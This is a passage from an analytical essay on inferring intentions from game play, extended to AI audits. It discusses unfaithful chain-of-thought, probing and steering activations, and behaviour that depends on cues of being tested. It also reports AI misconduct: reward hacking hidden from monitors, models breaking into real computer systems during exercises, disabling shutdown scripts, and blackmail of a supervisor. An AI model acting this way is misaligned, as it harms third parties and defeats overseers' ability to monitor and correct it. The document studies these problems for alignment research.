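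Group size could explain part of that trend. The seven-round games, which supplied 456 of the 628 Switchers, had groups of 10, 40 or 100 people, while most of the longer games had groups of three to five. One person's contribution hardly changes the average in a group of 100, so a player gains little from consistently encouraging or punishing the others.

It is also unclear whether Switchers have two intentions. Hausladen and colleagues reject noise as an explanation because the switching rate is close to 50%, but someone who chose between high and low contributions by tossing a coin would also switch about half the time. The model also predicts Switchers' contributions in the ten-round games less well than those of free riders, which they themselves attribute to noisier decisions.

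The number of intentions was partly a matter of judgement. Adding a second reward function improved predictions of new data the most, but a third, fourth and fifth each improved them further. The Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra parameters and for which lower is better, rose with every addition. By that criterion the best model had a single reward function, and therefore no switching between intentions.

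Hausladen and colleagues compared plots of people's contributions with the model's estimates and interpreted the two reward functions as "cooperative" and "defective" intentions. To label them consistently, they matched peaks in each estimated intention with peaks in contributions. A "cooperative intention" therefore goes with contributing more, whatever the person's reason.

Even a person with one constant goal could seem to change intentions. Suppose somebody wants only money, contributes early to keep the others contributing, and stops near the end. The model's description of the situation includes the other players' average contribution but not the round number, so it may represent this plan as a switch from intending to cooperate to intending to defect. Hausladen and colleagues interpret one of their clusters as containing such farsighted free riders. They also acknowledge that similar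 contributions can come from different motives.

The model also assumes the same discount weight on future rewards, 0.99, for everyone. Cao and colleagues showed that with one discount weight and one environment, many reward functions fit the behaviour equally well, and the method reports only one of them. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge the same ambiguity.

Hausladen and colleagues recommend patience with partners who defect, because Switchers' defections are often brief. This advice doesn't depend on inferring intentions. If a partner has usually returned to contributing after a lapse and continues to do so, waiting can be worthwhile whether the lapse came from a change of goal, an experiment or chance.

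## Do stated reasons or internal activations settle the question?

We can't tell from a record of moves whether a player cooperates out of selfishness, generosity or obedience, but with a language model there is other evidence. The model can write out its reasons before it chooses, and researchers who have a copy of it can examine its activations, the long lists of numbers it computes to produce each word.

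### What written reasons add to the moves

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran seven prisoner's dilemma tournaments with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The models wrote 31,949 short rationales, one before every move. They played against scripted strategies and one another for payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Their prompt gave a 10%, 25% or 75% chance that the match would end after each round. Newer models have since replaced all of those tested.

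In one match, Gemini's partner had cooperated for six rounds in a row. Gemini wrote that the partner was probably following AllC or a reciprocal strategy such as Tit-for-Tat, and that it would cooperate because defecting might provoke retaliation and lose it points later. The partner was actually following Win-Stay-Lose-Shift. Gemini's moves in this match would fit all three kinds of cooperator, but its rationale fits the selfish one. Gemini also stated what it expected of its partner, which Aoyagi and colleagues had to pay their volunteers to report. However, the prompt told the models to maximise their total score, so Gemini may only have been repeating its instructions.

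The rationales also help interpret a whole tournament. When each round had a 75% chance of being the last, Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in 2.2% of its moves and GPT-4o Mini in 95.7%. A classifier would label Gemini AllD and GPT AllC. Payne and Alloui-Cros had two language models code a 10% sample of the rationales, and both coders found a reference to the length of the match in 146 of Gemini's 148 rationales, but in only three of GPT's ten. Gemini also cooperated 85% of the time when the chance of ending was 10%. It was therefore probably defecting because the game was short, which an AllD player would not take into account.

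The two language models that coded the rationales disagreed about what counts as modelling an opponent. One required an explicit guess about the partner's strategy, while the other accepted any reasoning based on the partner's past moves. The paper also reports in one place that about 95% of Gemini's rationales mention the length of the match, but its counts elsewhere come to 70%.

Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that the models' stated rationales produce their moves. One piece of evidence is a mistake Gemini made in the tournament where each round had a 75% chance of being the last. It wrote that it expected a match to last four rounds, when the true average is 1.33, and then opened with cooperation, which it almost never did in that tournament. With these payoffs, always cooperating with a Grim partner does at least as well as defecting only if the chance of another round is at least 1/2. The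 true chance was 1/4, but an average of four rounds would imply 3/4, so cooperating made sense given Gemini's mistaken estimate.

That is suggestive, but a model already inclined to open with cooperation might have produced a number that supported that move. An experimenter could test this by changing "4" to "1.33" in the rationale and letting the model continue from there. Payne and Alloui-Cros didn't edit any rationales, so they rely on examples like this one and on correlations.

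The correlations have the same weakness. After a partner defected, OpenAI's models retaliated 76% of the time if their rationale discussed the partner's strategy, and never if it didn't. Thinking about the partner may have led them to retaliate. Or they may have already been going to retaliate and mentioned the partner's behaviour to explain it, which they would have had less reason to do if they were going to forgive. Payne and Alloui-Cros point out that a model writes its rationale before its move, in one continuous text. The rationale can therefore affect the move, but the order doesn't show how often it does.

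### Causes that the reasoning leaves out

Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning, often called its chain of thought, mentions something known to have influenced its answer. The usual test has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B".
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
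4. Check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test with six kinds of hint on two reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought before they answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so we can't assume that a long, careful explanation is complete.

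Young repeated the test on 12 models whose developers have published their weights, the numbers set during training. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rate also depended on the kind of hint, and was 53.9% across the 12 models for hints that let the model agree with somebody else's suggestion. Young also mentions an experiment in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

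Some of this variation comes from the measurement. Three methods of judging whether the reasoning acknowledged a hint gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same 10,276 cases. Models acknowledged hints about 87.5% of the time in the reasoning they wrote before answering, but only 28.6% of the time in the answer itself, according to a keyword count. Young suggests that models recognise the hint and then suppress it, though the gap may also arise because answers are shorter and leave out much else. Either way, someone who sees only a model's answer has worse evidence than someone who sees all its reasoning.

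An observer could run the same test in a game. Grok's cooperation, for instance, changed greatly when Han and colleagues rescaled the penalties. If Grok had said that it defected at the smallest scale because it distrusted its partner, without mentioning the size of the penalties, its explanation would have left out a factor that affected its behaviour.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to calling such reasoning unfaithful. A model's answer depends on an enormous number of calculations, and any readable account must omit most of them. The reasoning may therefore be incomplete without being false, and what it includes may still affect the answer.

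Zaman and Srivastava tested this on small models from the Llama and Gemma families. By the usual test, at least 80% of the reasoning that accompanied a changed answer was unfaithful. They then replaced all of that reasoning with three dots. In many settings, the answer changed more than 20% of the time, and in one, 60% of the time. In those cases, the written reasoning had some effect on the answer, even though it didn't mention the hint. In a further analysis, they found that part of a hint's influence could pass through reasoning that never mentioned it.

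In their other experiment, which is less reassuring, they sampled each model's reasoning repeatedly and counted how often at least one sample mentioned the hint. With the professor hint, the figure for Gemma reached nearly 90% after 16 samples. A model that mentions the hint in just 13% of its samples would reach about the same figure, so someone who reads one explanation of one move would still usually find no mention of the hint. For two other kinds of hint, including one placed in the formatting of the prompt, extra samples made little difference.

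Critics and defenders of written reasoning are partly answering different questions. If an experimenter removes or changes a stated reason and the choice changes, the reason probably contributed to the choice. But a reason's absence from the text is weak evidence that it played no part, since a model that never mentions exploiting its partner may still be doing so.

*Thought Branches* (2025) proposes finding where an influence enters a model's reasoning by restarting the model many times from different points and comparing the final answers. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, the model might defect in half its continuations after the first sentence of its rationale and in nearly all of them after the second, so the second sentence would be the one to examine. If the model defected in nearly all of its continuations before it had written anything, the rationale would explain very little.

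### Training that penalises the reasoning

How much a model's reasoning reveals also depends on its training. Chen and colleagues trained models in settings where using a hint earned more reward. The models learned to use the hints, which is a form of reward hacking (earning reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring), but they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Developers can unintentionally make a model's stated reasons less reliable. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run in which pressure against reward hacking also affected the model's written reasoning. The run was not part of any production model, so the figures don't describe Gemini 4 Argon itself. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), hacking-related words became 61% less frequent, while solution features associated with hacking became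 26% more common. The share of hacks that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

Suppose the number of hacks also rose by 26%. For every 100 hacks at the start, about 89 would have been openly discussed in the model's reasoning. By the end there would have been 126 hacks, about 80 of them openly discussed. A monitor who relied on the reasoning would have seen the number of hacks fall by about 10% when it had risen by 26%.

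In a similar run after Google had removed the pressure on the reasoning, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the pressure caused the drop.

If developers penalised a game-playing model for rationales that mention exploiting a partner, the model might stop exploiting partners, or it might only stop writing about it. Its moves could show which had happened, but its rationales would omit exploitation in either case. An observer therefore needs to know whether training rewarded or penalised the content of a model's rationales before treating them as evidence of a goal.

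### Reading a variable from activations

Activations may show what a model doesn't write. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites an experiment in which activations showed that models had reached an answer early but kept writing reasoning as if the answer were still undecided.

The standard method is called probing. Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of neural networks, train a simple formula to recover some variable from the activations. They call this formula a probe, but here it will be called a readout, to avoid confusion with the histories and opponents that observers choose as probes. A typical readout for a yes-or-no variable is

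p = σ(v · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, v is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The formula multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the results, and uses the function σ to turn the total into a probability. The weights v define a direction in the space of possible activations, and the readout measures how far h lies along it.

In May 2026, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, applied this method to three open models, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. The models played three kinds of game:

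- repeated games with two options, A and B, against an opponent that chose A with a fixed probability
- a version of poker with three players and 20 cards
- The Chameleon, in which one player doesn't know a secret word and tries to avoid discovery

In each game the researchers knew something hidden from the model, such as the opponent's probability of choosing A. They recorded activations from the model's middle layers just before it chose its move. They trained readouts on some of the games and tested them on others. They also asked the models in words for the same information.

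In four of five comparisons, the readouts were more accurate than the models' verbal answers. The exception was the secret word in The Chameleon, for which the researchers had to use a cruder readout. A model's statement about its opponent can therefore be a poor guide to the information it has. The same problem applies to the rationales in the tournaments run by Payne and Alloui-Cros, where a model's stated guess about its partner might be worse than the one it holds internally.

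A readout can succeed by computing the answer itself. For instance, if the activations contained only a copy of the history, the readout could still count how often the opponent chose A. Sobotka and colleagues checked for this by training an equally simple formula on the raw information in the prompt. The formula did nearly as well as the readout at estimating the opponent's fixed probability, which is close to a simple average of past moves. But it did little better than chance at identifying the opponent's type or the game's equilibrium, which a simple weighted sum can't compute. The model must have done some of the calculation for those two.

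The readouts became less accurate when the models had to combine several steps. When the prompt described two possible opponents by how often each chose A, the readouts for the larger models identified the right one more than 75% of the time. When each opponent's habits also depended on whether a round was labelled blue or red, accuracy fell below 65%. The models also became worse at updating their estimates as games went on. By round 10 of the two-option games, the correlation between their updates and those Bayes' rule prescribes had fallen to less than half its initial value.

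### Why a model may not use what researchers can read

The models often played badly even when their activations contained the information they needed to play well. Sobotka and colleagues calculated the best reply to the opponent from each readout's estimate. Suppose A earns 5 points against A and 1 against B, while B earns 3 against A and 4 against B. If the readout gives an 80% chance that the opponent will choose A, then A earns 4.2 points on average and B earns 3.2, so the best reply is A.

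In about 95% of games, the best reply to the readout's estimate would have earned more than the model's own play. For Llama, using that reply would have captured 96.2% of the possible improvement. Llama's own play covered only 34.4% of the gap between random and perfect play.

One cause was a preference for the letter A. When A was the best reply, the models often gave it a probability above 90%, but they were much less consistent when the best reply was B. When the researchers relabelled the options, the models still preferred whichever option was labelled A.

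A readout's accuracy depends on whether information is present in the activations, not on whether later parts of the network use it to choose a move. Suppose a simplified model has two activations, h₁, which records how often the partner has cooperated, and h₂, which records a preference for one of the letters. If the model chooses its move from h₂ alone, a readout can recover the partner's cooperation rate perfectly from h₁, although that rate has no effect on the move.

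Good play also doesn't show that a model uses the variable researchers have in mind. In the hardest version of the task, the two types of opponent had different payoffs, and a player had to work out how each type would behave. The readouts performed worst here, yet the larger models chose the best reply more often than in the easier versions. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that the models may have responded directly to the opponent's past moves, without first identifying its type.

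### Changing the activations

To find out whether a variable affects a choice, researchers can change the activations directly. This method is called steering. While the model is processing its prompt, they replace h with

h + αv

where v is usually the direction that the readout found and α sets the size of the push. The prompt stays the same. If the model's choices change in the way the interpretation predicts, this is evidence that the direction plays a causal part, which no amount of accurate reading could provide.

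Sobotka and colleagues steered the models towards believing that they faced a different opponent, then compared the resulting choices with those the models made when they really faced that opponent. In the two-option games, steering moved the choices closer to this target in about 70% of trials, where chance would give 50%. For gpt-oss in poker, the figure was about 50%. The steering direction has some influence in the simpler games, but much less than one would expect if the models chose their moves mainly from it.

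A weak result has at least two explanations. The model may have an accurate estimate but use it poorly, or it may use a richer representation that the readout's direction captures only in part, so pushing along that direction leaves most of the representation unchanged. Sobotka and colleagues don't claim to know which is right, but they point out that every later part of the network begins by taking weighted sums of the activations, so it can easily access anything a simple readout can recover.

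A strong steering result can also be misleading. In the two-activation example, suppose cooperative partners also tended to appear in games where the model was biased towards the letter for cooperation. A readout trained on noisy data might then give weight to both h₁ and h₂. Steering along the readout's direction would change the model's moves, but only by changing its bias towards a letter. Experimenters can guard against this by relabelling the options and by checking that a random push of the same size doesn't have the same effect.

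Telling a model the readout's estimate in words affected its choices much more than leaving the estimate in its activations. It reduced the preference for A but didn't consistently raise scores. The problem is also smaller in some newer models. For GPT-5.4 Mini, whose activations outsiders can't inspect, the gap between stated estimates and moves largely disappeared in games with two options but returned in games with three.

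### Finding a plan

Goals and intentions concern the future more than an estimate of an opponent does, and their nearest internal counterpart is a plan. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues found one in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets. The network had learned the game from rewards, with no planning procedure written into it. The researchers trained readouts of its activations to predict, for each square of the board, which way the player would later step onto it and which way the player would later push a box off it. Together, the readouts showed the route several moves before the player took it.

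The researchers then altered the activations for particular squares to represent a different route, and the player often followed the new one. A readout alone might predict a route merely from the layout of the puzzle. Because the researchers changed the activations but not the puzzle, the result showed that the network was using the route it represented.

This is better evidence of looking ahead than any record of moves, since a large enough lookup table could make the same moves without storing a route. But it still doesn't show what the player wants. The route ends with boxes on targets, and the network could value that outcome, the reward that usually followed it, or just placing the next box. In the prisoner's dilemma, an internal plan to cooperate until round 9 and then defect would rule out both AllC and Tit-for-Tat but fit many different goals.

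### What should a direction be called?

Suppose researchers find a direction in a model's activations that rises whenever a partner defects. When they steer the model further along it, the model defects. They might be tempted to call it "the intention to punish", but it could be at least three things:

| Possible name | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Memory of a defection | The value also rises when the model reads about a game between two strangers |
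| Expectation of another defection | The value falls when the prompt guarantees that the partner will now cooperate |
| Aim to punish | The value stays high, and the model still defects, when defecting costs it points and can't affect the partner's later moves |

The original experiment can't show which of these names is right, because steering would produce defection in each case. Tests that change the situation, as Ward and colleagues' tests of intention do, could show this. Even the last result wouldn't be conclusive, since a model following an instruction to retaliate would behave the same way.

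The problem begins when researchers train the readout, because they need examples with correct labels. Sobotka and colleagues had correct labels for the opponent's strategy because they had chosen it themselves. They call what the readout recovers a "belief", but explain that this need not be a belief in the philosopher's sense. A model's own aims have no such answer key, and each possible source of labels has a weakness:

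- With labels taken from moves, the readout predicts moves, and "intention" again means little more than strategy.
- With labels taken from the prompt, such as "You are selfish", the readout may detect only the persona. Qwen cooperated far more under the selfish persona than under the cooperative one.
- With labels taken from the model's stated reasons, the readout inherits whatever those reasons leave out.

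Researchers could get better labels from situations in which different goals require different moves. A readout trained on many such situations might then identify a goal even where different goals lead to the same moves, such as ten rounds of mutual cooperation. It would have to work in kinds of game absent from its training data, because otherwise it might have learned to identify the games instead of the goal. Such a readout would be an advance over classifying moves alone, but the meaning of its output would still depend on the behaviour used to assign the labels.

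### Does internal evidence need behaviour behind it?

*To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral*, an essay from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, is about what makes evidence "legible", meaning able to convince the people who would have to act on it. In its example, a sophisticated readout indicates that an AI system's action would have terrible consequences and is unlikely to be an accident, but nobody can understand how the action would cause them. Redwood doubts that decision-makers would shut down a valuable system on that basis, even if the method had strong theoretical and experimental support. It expects that legible evidence will have to rest at least partly on behaviour that many people can understand.

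Internal evidence can still be useful. Redwood suggests using it to search for inputs on which a system does something plainly bad, which people can then see for themselves, but warns against searching too hard, since enough optimisation might make any model look bad. Internal evidence could also help interpret a known act, for example by indicating whether an attempt to sabotage research was deliberate. Redwood accepts that readings of a system's reasoning could persuade people if the suspicious parts also predicted what the system did.

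One reply is that Redwood's argument is about what will convince people, not what is true. When hypotheses about a system predict the same behaviour in every test so far, sometimes only examining its internals can tell them apart, as with a player that plans ahead and a table that stores the same moves. The first clear behavioural evidence might also come too late to prevent harm if a system would misbehave only when the stakes were high enough.

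People also trust many instruments they don't understand. Few patients could explain how a blood test works, but they act on the result because such tests have a record of being right. People could come to trust a readout for the same reason. Developers could agree in advance that a certain reading will trigger a pause or an investigation, which would avoid arguments about the method after a bad result. Redwood mentions commitments of this kind. One reader took the essay as a challenge to interpretability researchers to explain their results better.

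This reply is persuasive about the long run, but it also supports part of Redwood's point. Doctors could establish that a blood test was reliable because they could compare its results with what happened to patients. Researchers need to check a readout of an AI system's aims in a similar way, using systems whose aims they already know, perhaps because they trained the systems to have them.

Developers would also have to be careful how they used a trusted readout. Redwood suggests that a sufficiently robust one could help them test ways of removing bad aims, possibly including training against the readout. Another commenter objects that such training might only teach the system to hide its aims from the readout. Google's training run supports this concern, because pressure on the written reasoning made hacking harder to see but no less common.

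## What can an audit conclude about an AI system's aims?

An audit tests an AI system to help people decide whether to release it, restrict it or trust it with a task. Auditors can run only a finite number of tests, and the system may be able to tell when it is being tested. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) works out what these two facts imply.

### What a pass identifies

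An evaluation regime, E, is a fixed testing procedure, such as a benchmark, a set of hostile prompts or a series of games. It can produce only a finite set of histories, H(E). Besides the history, the system may respond to a cue z, which is anything it can observe that is more common in tests than in real use. A hypothesis θ gives the probability π(a | h, z) of every action a, given cue z, after every possible history h, including those outside H(E).

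Let P(D | θ, E) be the probability that θ gives to a set of test results D, and let θ* be the true hypothesis. The indistinguishability set contains every hypothesis that is observationally equivalent to the truth under E:

{ θ : P(D | θ, E) = P(D | θ*, E) for every D }

Santos-Grueiro's theorem has three assumptions:

1. The auditor sees only behaviour within H(E).
2. The hypotheses under consideration include systems that respond to the cue.
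3. Two of these hypotheses predict the same behaviour throughout H(E) and different behaviour elsewhere.

Therefore, no test under E can distinguish those two hypotheses. The probability of a test record is the product of the probabilities of the auditor's inputs and the system's actions, averaged over the cue. The auditor follows the same procedure under both hypotheses, and by the third assumption the system's actions have the same probabilities too, so each test record has the same probability under both.

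The conclusion follows almost directly from the third assumption. Moore's theorem is more surprising, because Moore proved that a rival machine always exists. Santos-Grueiro adds the cue, which explains why more tests of the same kind may not help. Suppose a language model plays Tit-for-Tat when its prompt looks like an experiment and AllD otherwise. An auditor could run all 512 ten-round games, learn the model's complete strategy under the experimental prompt, and never see it play AllD. Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model to show that behaviour can depend on signs of a test in practice.

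A pass therefore shows only that a system belongs to a class whose members may have different aims. In Santos-Grueiro's example, an agent has to cross a grid that contains lava and a bridge. All 1,000 test layouts have guardrails beside the bridge, but only half the layouts in real use do. One agent avoids lava everywhere. Another needs the guardrails to find its way, and a third wants the shortest route and takes a risky shortcut when it sees few guardrails. All three cross safely in the tests. Removing the guardrails would distinguish the first agent from the other two, but a fall into the lava wouldn't show whether the agent was lost or taking a shortcut.

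Auditors can reduce the problem by making tests harder to recognise. Let I(Z; R) be the information that everything the system observes gives about whether it is in a test or in real use, measured in natural units and with the two equally likely. If the setting affects the system's actions only through what it observes, the largest possible gap V between the probabilities of an action in the two settings satisfies

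V ≤ √(2 × I(Z; R))

If the system's only evidence of whether it is in a test or in real use is a yes-or-no cue that is right 60% of the time, I(Z; R) is about 0.02, so no action can be more than about 20 percentage points more common in real use than in tests. With a cue that is right only 51% of the time, the limit is 2 points, which is still a large difference for an action as serious as breaking into somebody's computer.

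Failing a test can be more conclusive than passing one. A single attack refutes the claim that a system never attacks computers outside its task. A thousand runs without an attack don't prove the claim, but they do show with 95% confidence that the system attacks in fewer than about 0.3% of situations chosen in the same way. Neither result is enough to establish the system's aims. An attack could come from a slip, a misunderstanding or a harmful aim, and a system could complete every run without attacking because it has good aims or because it recognises that it is being tested.

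### Audits with a known answer

Auditors normally can't check their conclusions about a system's aims, because nobody knows the right answer. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic avoided this problem by training an objective into a language model and asking four teams to find out what was wrong with it.

The hidden objective was to get high scores from reward models, the programs that rate a language model's answers during training. The researchers first taught the model about a list of supposed flaws in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of them. The teams didn't know any of this. Three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send the model prompts and read its replies.

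The three teams with full access found the objective, but the fourth, which had restricted access, didn't. The successful methods included searching the training data, prompting the model to reveal more than usual, and using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into features that people can often interpret. The result suggests that access matters a great deal, but with only one restricted team, some of the difference could be due to the team itself.

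A model that puts chocolate in a recipe might have an isolated quirk or might be trying to get a high score from a reward model. The researchers distinguished these explanations by testing whether the model would exploit reward-model flaws it had read about but had never been trained to exploit. It did, which separately learned habits would not explain.

Because the researchers knew the answer, they could count how many teams got it right. But all four teams examined the same altered model, so the exercise couldn't show how often auditors would report a hidden objective in a model that had none. The exercise may also have been easier than a real audit, because the training data contained documents describing the flaws. An aim that developed by accident might not leave such obvious evidence.

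A known answer can also show whether a test can detect bad behaviour. In September 2026, Anthropic simulated an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, using an exercise that the model couldn't complete honestly. Eight ordinary Claude models never carried out the attack, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in its scoring did so in 38% of runs. Without that version, readers couldn't tell whether the eight models had shown restraint or the test was one that no model would fail.

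### Four break-ins and what the models believed

That simulation was part of an investigation into four real incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' computer systems. All four happened during cybersecurity exercises in which the model's task was to break into a fictional target and retrieve a secret piece of text. The prompts stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

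In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gave a first account of three of the incidents. At the time, Anthropic thought these were closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that the internet around them was simulated. In September, it withdrew that interpretation and accepted that it had relied too heavily on the models' statements as evidence of their beliefs.

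In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen machines installed the package, and the model used a password leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. When researchers showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence on its own, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in only 1% of its actions. It could evidently interpret the evidence correctly, but something about the situation led it to a different conclusion.

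Researchers then edited the transcripts and let the models continue from the edited versions. This tests which facts a model's behaviour depends on, much as the "banana" experiment by Ward and colleagues did:

| Model | Change to the transcript | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, about to choose the PyPI plan | Signs that the internet was real | It said the target might be real in 88% of runs instead of 11%, but acted outside the exercise about as often as before (roughly 45%) |
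| Mythos 5 | A line stating outright that the host was on the public internet | It stopped pursuing the original upload in every run |
| Opus 4.7, attacking a real company | A record showing a long-established business | It continued to act against the company in 67% of runs, compared with 69% before |
| Opus 4.7 | A banner on the company's system prohibiting access | It continued in 23% of runs, mostly only reading data |
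| Opus 4.7 | A message from the operator prohibiting access | It stopped in every run |

The results for Opus 4.7 are fairly easy to interpret. It identified the company as real but assumed that the exercise included it, since its name was almost the same as the fictional target's. Its behaviour changed in response to evidence about permission, but not evidence about whether the company was real. It could easily have questioned its assumption but did so in only 1.5% of replays. When researchers asked who had authorised the attack, it conceded every time that nobody had.

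Mythos 5's behaviour is harder to explain. Signs that the situation was real changed what it said but not what it did, so its stated belief that it was in a simulation can't fully account for its actions. It did act differently when told outright that the situation was real, although in 22% of those runs it looked for a simulated place to upload the package instead. It may have kept going as long as there was some chance that nothing was real. That would still be reckless, because the model would be risking harm to other people based on a possibility it had never properly checked.

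Anthropic found recklessness, which it defines as a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task, and reasoning biased towards continuing. A model could show both without wanting to cause harm. Some evidence against such a desire comes from a third model, which the company had built for internal research. After the model's target had shut down, researchers offered it a way to end the exercise without penalty, and it accepted within four turns in every run. A model that wanted to break into other people's computers for its own sake would have had little reason to accept.

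In the real incident, the same model recognised a company's name, decided the company was off limits and stopped. When researchers replayed that moment many times, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs. An auditor who saw only the original transcript would probably have thought the model more cautious than it was.

The assessment also found no attempt to conceal evidence or evade oversight, and no goal beyond the assigned task. Researchers read the models' actions and reasoning, questioned the models at many points, and scanned about 481 million other transcripts for similar incidents. This is good evidence that nothing obvious of this kind took place, but it is weaker than the evidence of recklessness, because the researchers can point to reckless actions, while a search that finds no concealment may have missed some.

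Some results leave room for doubt about Mythos 5's candour. It acknowledged possible real-world harm in 27% of its answers when researchers told it that the operators wouldn't read them, and in 13% otherwise. A tool that translates activations into text also indicated that the environment was real in 44 of the 234 actions where the model had called it simulated. Such tools can produce false explanations. Anthropic treats this evidence as weak and found nothing to show that the model knew its reasoning was misleading.

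The stated reasoning misled one of Anthropic's monitors, a language model that reviews transcripts for dangerous behaviour. The monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the reasoning and about 50% when it couldn't. Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, to conduct a separate investigation of the incidents.

Anthropic's testing before release had not revealed misbehaviour this severe, partly because it had never included a cybersecurity exercise with mixed signs of whether it was real and no permitted solution. The company then built one. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 simulated runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. In every run with such an action, the model had correctly treated the situation as fake in some way. The runs therefore can't show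 how often these models would do this if they believed the situation was real.

### Do models that resist shutdown want to survive?

In a lecture in July 2025, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton described an experiment in which a chatbot facing replacement copied itself to another server. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), he said that "this thing really doesn't want to be shut down". A different experiment became the main test of this interpretation.

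Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research asked 13 models, since replaced by newer ones, to solve a series of maths problems. Partway through, a message warned that requesting the next problem would shut the model down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems, for instance by disabling the shutdown script. Thorstad (2026) reports in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

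These models might have valued their own survival, or they might only have been trying to finish the problems. Google DeepMind's interpretability team compared the two explanations by changing the instructions. The table shows how often Gemini 2.5 Pro complied immediately, in 1,000 attempts under each condition:

| Condition | Complied |
|---|---|
| No instruction about shutdown in advance | 7% |
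| Advance instruction to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over everything else, with an explanation of how to comply | 100% |
| The same, but the model will also be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

The last condition is the most useful because, once the task is done, a model aiming only to finish it would have no reason to resist shutdown, while a model aiming to survive would have as much reason as before. The model's written reasoning also fits the aim of finishing the task. When it failed to comply, it wrote that it needed to complete the task or save its progress. Its reasoning also often raised the question of whether getting past the shutdown was the real puzzle.

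The team didn't rule out a mild preference for survival that clear instructions override. It also didn't test Grok 4, the model whose resistance is hardest to explain as misunderstanding. After the original researchers clarified their instructions, Grok 4 still resisted 72% of the time when told to allow a shutdown, and 67% of the time when told to allow it even if it interrupted the task. Resistance fell to 2% only when the instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction", but it is hard to see what was unclear about the instruction that Grok 4 resisted 67% of the time.

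Thorstad argues against drawing broad conclusions from the original study because it used one kind of task, in which resisting shutdown did no significant harm, and because most of the persistent resistance came from one of the 13 models. He accepts that models may resist shutdown in some situations, but says this is far from showing that they would do so when their actions threatened a catastrophe.

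Other safety researchers accept the DeepMind results but don't find them very reassuring. They worry that almost any goal gives a system a reason to avoid shutdown, because a system that is off can't pursue the goal. A model that disables a shutdown script to finish some maths problems is doing what this argument predicts, even if it has no instinct for survival. Developers can add an instruction about shutdown, but they would need another for every other harmful action that might help with a task.

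Defenders of the DeepMind interpretation reply that the source of the goal matters. If it comes from the prompt, developers can state plainly what should take priority, and capable models should understand them. A goal that training has built into a model, and that persists across prompts, would be much harder to control. The two sides largely agree about why Gemini resisted, but they disagree about how well written instructions about priorities will work for more capable systems.

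Another experiment's results are harder to explain by conflicting instructions. In 2025, Anthropic gave Claude 4 access to fictional emails revealing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair, and the model threatened to expose the affair. In a later version with several companies' models, most still resorted to blackmail when they had no explicit goal and the emails said that the replacement would have the same priorities. Some wrote that self-preservation was essential, while others expressed distrust of the supervisor or the description of the replacement. Because the researchers had removed the task, clarifying its priority couldn't resolve why the models resorted to blackmail. But researchers at the UK AI Security Institute have argued that the story itself may have encouraged it.

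### Lessons from ape language research

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. A chimpanzee named Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, and her trainers took this as a new phrase. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded every exchange with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the right signs. Earlier researchers had collected impressive examples without asking how often they would occur by chance.

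Summerfield and colleagues see four similar weaknesses in the work on scheming:

- It relies heavily on anecdotes. In one famous case, GPT-4 pretended to be blind so that a hired worker would solve a test designed to keep out bots. Accounts of it often omit that a researcher suggested hiring the worker and did the web browsing.
- Many studies lack hypotheses and control conditions. In one, researchers told a model to underperform on certain questions and it did, which is also what an obedient model would do.
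- Researchers haven't agreed what would count as evidence of scheming. Some count harmful behaviour that the prompt requests, while others require the model to act without a request.
- Papers describe models as "pretending" or "willing" when the experiments haven't established beliefs or desires.

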